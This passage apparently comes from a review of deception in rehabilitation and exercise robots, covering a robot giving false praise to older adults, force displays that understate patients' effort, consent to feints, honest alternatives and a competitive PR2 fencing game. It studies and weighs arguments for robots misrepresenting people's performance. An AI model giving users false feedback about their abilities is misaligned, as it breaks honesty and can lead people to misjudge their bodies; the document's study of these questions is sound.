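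In their experiment, 34 people with an average age of 69 sorted pills into weekly boxes while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot or a screen gave feedback on each answer. Half the participants always got accurate feedback. The others got positive feedback even for wrong answers once they had made more than two mistakes. With the robot, this false feedback occurred about twice per person.

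People who received false praise reported significantly less frustration, time pressure and effort, but they did not answer better. With the robot, they averaged 5.3 correct answers, compared with 6.6 for those who heard the truth, though this difference was not statistically significant. Shim and Arkin suggest that the praise made people more engaged. But the effort question asked how hard people had worked, so a lower rating might mean that they tried less, which in rehabilitation would be the opposite of the deception's purpose.

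The participants were close to undecided on whether a robot may hide or misrepresent information to help people, with an average rating of 3.24 out of 5. Acceptance rose slightly when the question named a specific setting. They also rated the robot's feedback as more trustworthy than the screen's, so false praise may be more convincing from a robot, but it may also put more trust at risk.

### Arguments for and against deceiving patients

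Some patients can do more than they attempt. Matsuoka and colleagues mention old habits, low confidence and fear of failure as reasons. A display that understates how much force patients are exerting gets them past these obstacles, and someone who came to therapy to recover might well approve of the result.

However, if patients underestimate themselves, the display makes the problem worse, because it keeps showing the old level while they improve. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute itself observes that a long period without progress may discourage patients from attempting more. A therapist could avoid this by showing patients the true figures after each session, as good evidence of what they can do. Patients would then know about the distortion in the next session, but the treadmill results suggest it might still work.

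Patients could also consent in advance to occasional false feedback without knowing when it will come, much as a player accepts that an opponent may feint. Advance consent fails for people who cannot understand what they are agreeing to. For example, the confusion used to justify deceiving residents with the fake bus stop also makes it hard for them to consent.

Deception also carries the risk that patients will misjudge their own bodies. In the 2005 study by Brewer and colleagues, the visual display accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the effort people reported, even when the display was distorted. Supporters of deception can count this as an advantage, because the exercise feels no harder. But a patient who judges effort by the screen may not notice when they are overdoing it. A therapist who sees the true force can set a limit during the session. Outside the session, a patient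 may avoid tasks they could manage or, after false praise, attempt something unsafe.

It is harder to say how much trust people would lose if they discovered a deception. Zhong, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Bringing Psychological Strategies to Robot-Assisted Physiotherapy for Enhanced Treatment Efficacy*, warn that a mismatch between what patients expect and what a robot can do may weaken trust. They asked 84 patients and 28 therapists, all with experience of therapy robots, about eight ways to improve the robots. Feedback on performance received the most agreement, which suggests that patients would mind if it were false. But the survey recorded opinions and did not test what happens when a patient discovers a deception.

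On this evidence, a therapist who wants to use a distorted display should start by telling the patient about it. Hiding the distortion would be justified only if it worked clearly better than disclosing it, and only with prior consent, a limit on the true force and an honest account afterwards. There is even less reason for a robot to pretend to be weak, because it can give less help and say so.

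### Open ways to keep people working

The treadmill, pill-sorting and tower experiments each compared deception with an honest version of the same activity. Studies of other open methods had no deceptive condition, so they can show that a method is promising but not that it works as well as deception.

Announcing that help will decrease is the simplest of these methods. The patient would know that a movement felt harder because the robot was doing less, and would not mistake this for a loss of strength. None of the studies described here in which a robot reduced its help compared announcing the reduction with making it silently or with having the robot pretend to be weak.

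A robot can also show patients how much of the work they are doing. *Influences of the biofeedback content on robotic post-stroke gait rehabilitation* compared two displays for stroke patients walking with the Lokomat, one showing the torque at their joints and the other the electrical activity of their muscles. With the torque display, the robot exerted significantly less force at the hips throughout the step, and at the knees while the foot was on the ground. With the muscle display, it exerted more force at some joints and less at only one. Patients stayed motivated with both. An accurate display can therefore reduce how much a robot has to do, depending on what it shows. Stating the patient's share of the work directly might be easier to understand, but neither display did this.

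In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, patients and therapists together ranked adjustable difficulty second in importance among the eight proposals, after natural movement. Adjustable difficulty could achieve much of what the distorted display does. The software could raise the target to 2.5 newtons and show the patient the change, instead of secretly requiring 2.5 newtons to fill the bar. Comparing the two versions would show whether the secrecy adds anything.

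### A robot that competes openly

Competition gives people a reason to work hard without deceiving them about the robot's goal. In *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*, Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022) built a fencing game for a person and a PR2, a two-armed robot about the size of an adult. Each holds a bat. For 20 seconds, the person tries to keep their bat inside a target area between the two players while the robot tries to block it. The person earns a point for every hundredth of a second their bat is in the area, loses 10 points whenever the bats touch there, and gains 10 if the robot's bat waits there for more than two seconds.

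The robot learned to play through reinforcement learning against a simulated opponent that was also learning, and then played against people. In the first study, 16 people played five games against each of four learned strategies. Their peak heart rate was above their resting rate in more than 99 per cent of games and above their walking rate in 92.6 per cent. In 29 per cent of games, it was 20 to 58 per cent above their walking rate, although they had to keep their feet planted.

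Heart rate is an imperfect measure of exercise here, since it was also higher when people felt frustrated, intimidated or mentally stretched. Of the participants, 87.5 per cent enjoyed the game, but only 56 per cent thought such a robot would make them more engaged in exercise, rising to 71 per cent among those who exercised for less than three hours a week. Yang and colleagues did not compare the game with ordinary exercise or follow people over weeks, so it is not known whether participants would have kept playing.

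In a second study, ten people played ten games against one of the learned strategies and ten against a handwritten rule that kept the robot's bat between the person's bat and the target. Players' scores rose by about 30 points a game against the rule but only 16 against the learned strategy. Four people called the rule repetitive or predictable, and seven of the ten thought the learned strategy was more intelligent. As with the cars, a robot that people cannot easily predict stays challenging for longer.

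That may suit someone who exercises for fun better than a patient who needs to see progress. Yang and colleagues cite one experiment in which competing against a high-performing robot slightly discouraged people, and another in which most people preferred cooperative games to competitive ones. A therapy robot might therefore compete at a level the patient can choose and see.

A robot can openly try to win and still feint, and the learned strategies may have included movements that misled people about where the bat was going. Yang and colleagues did not test for this. To find out whether feints keep people more engaged than honest competition alone, a researcher would need to have the same people return for many sessions and compare two robots that they beat equally often, only one of which feints.
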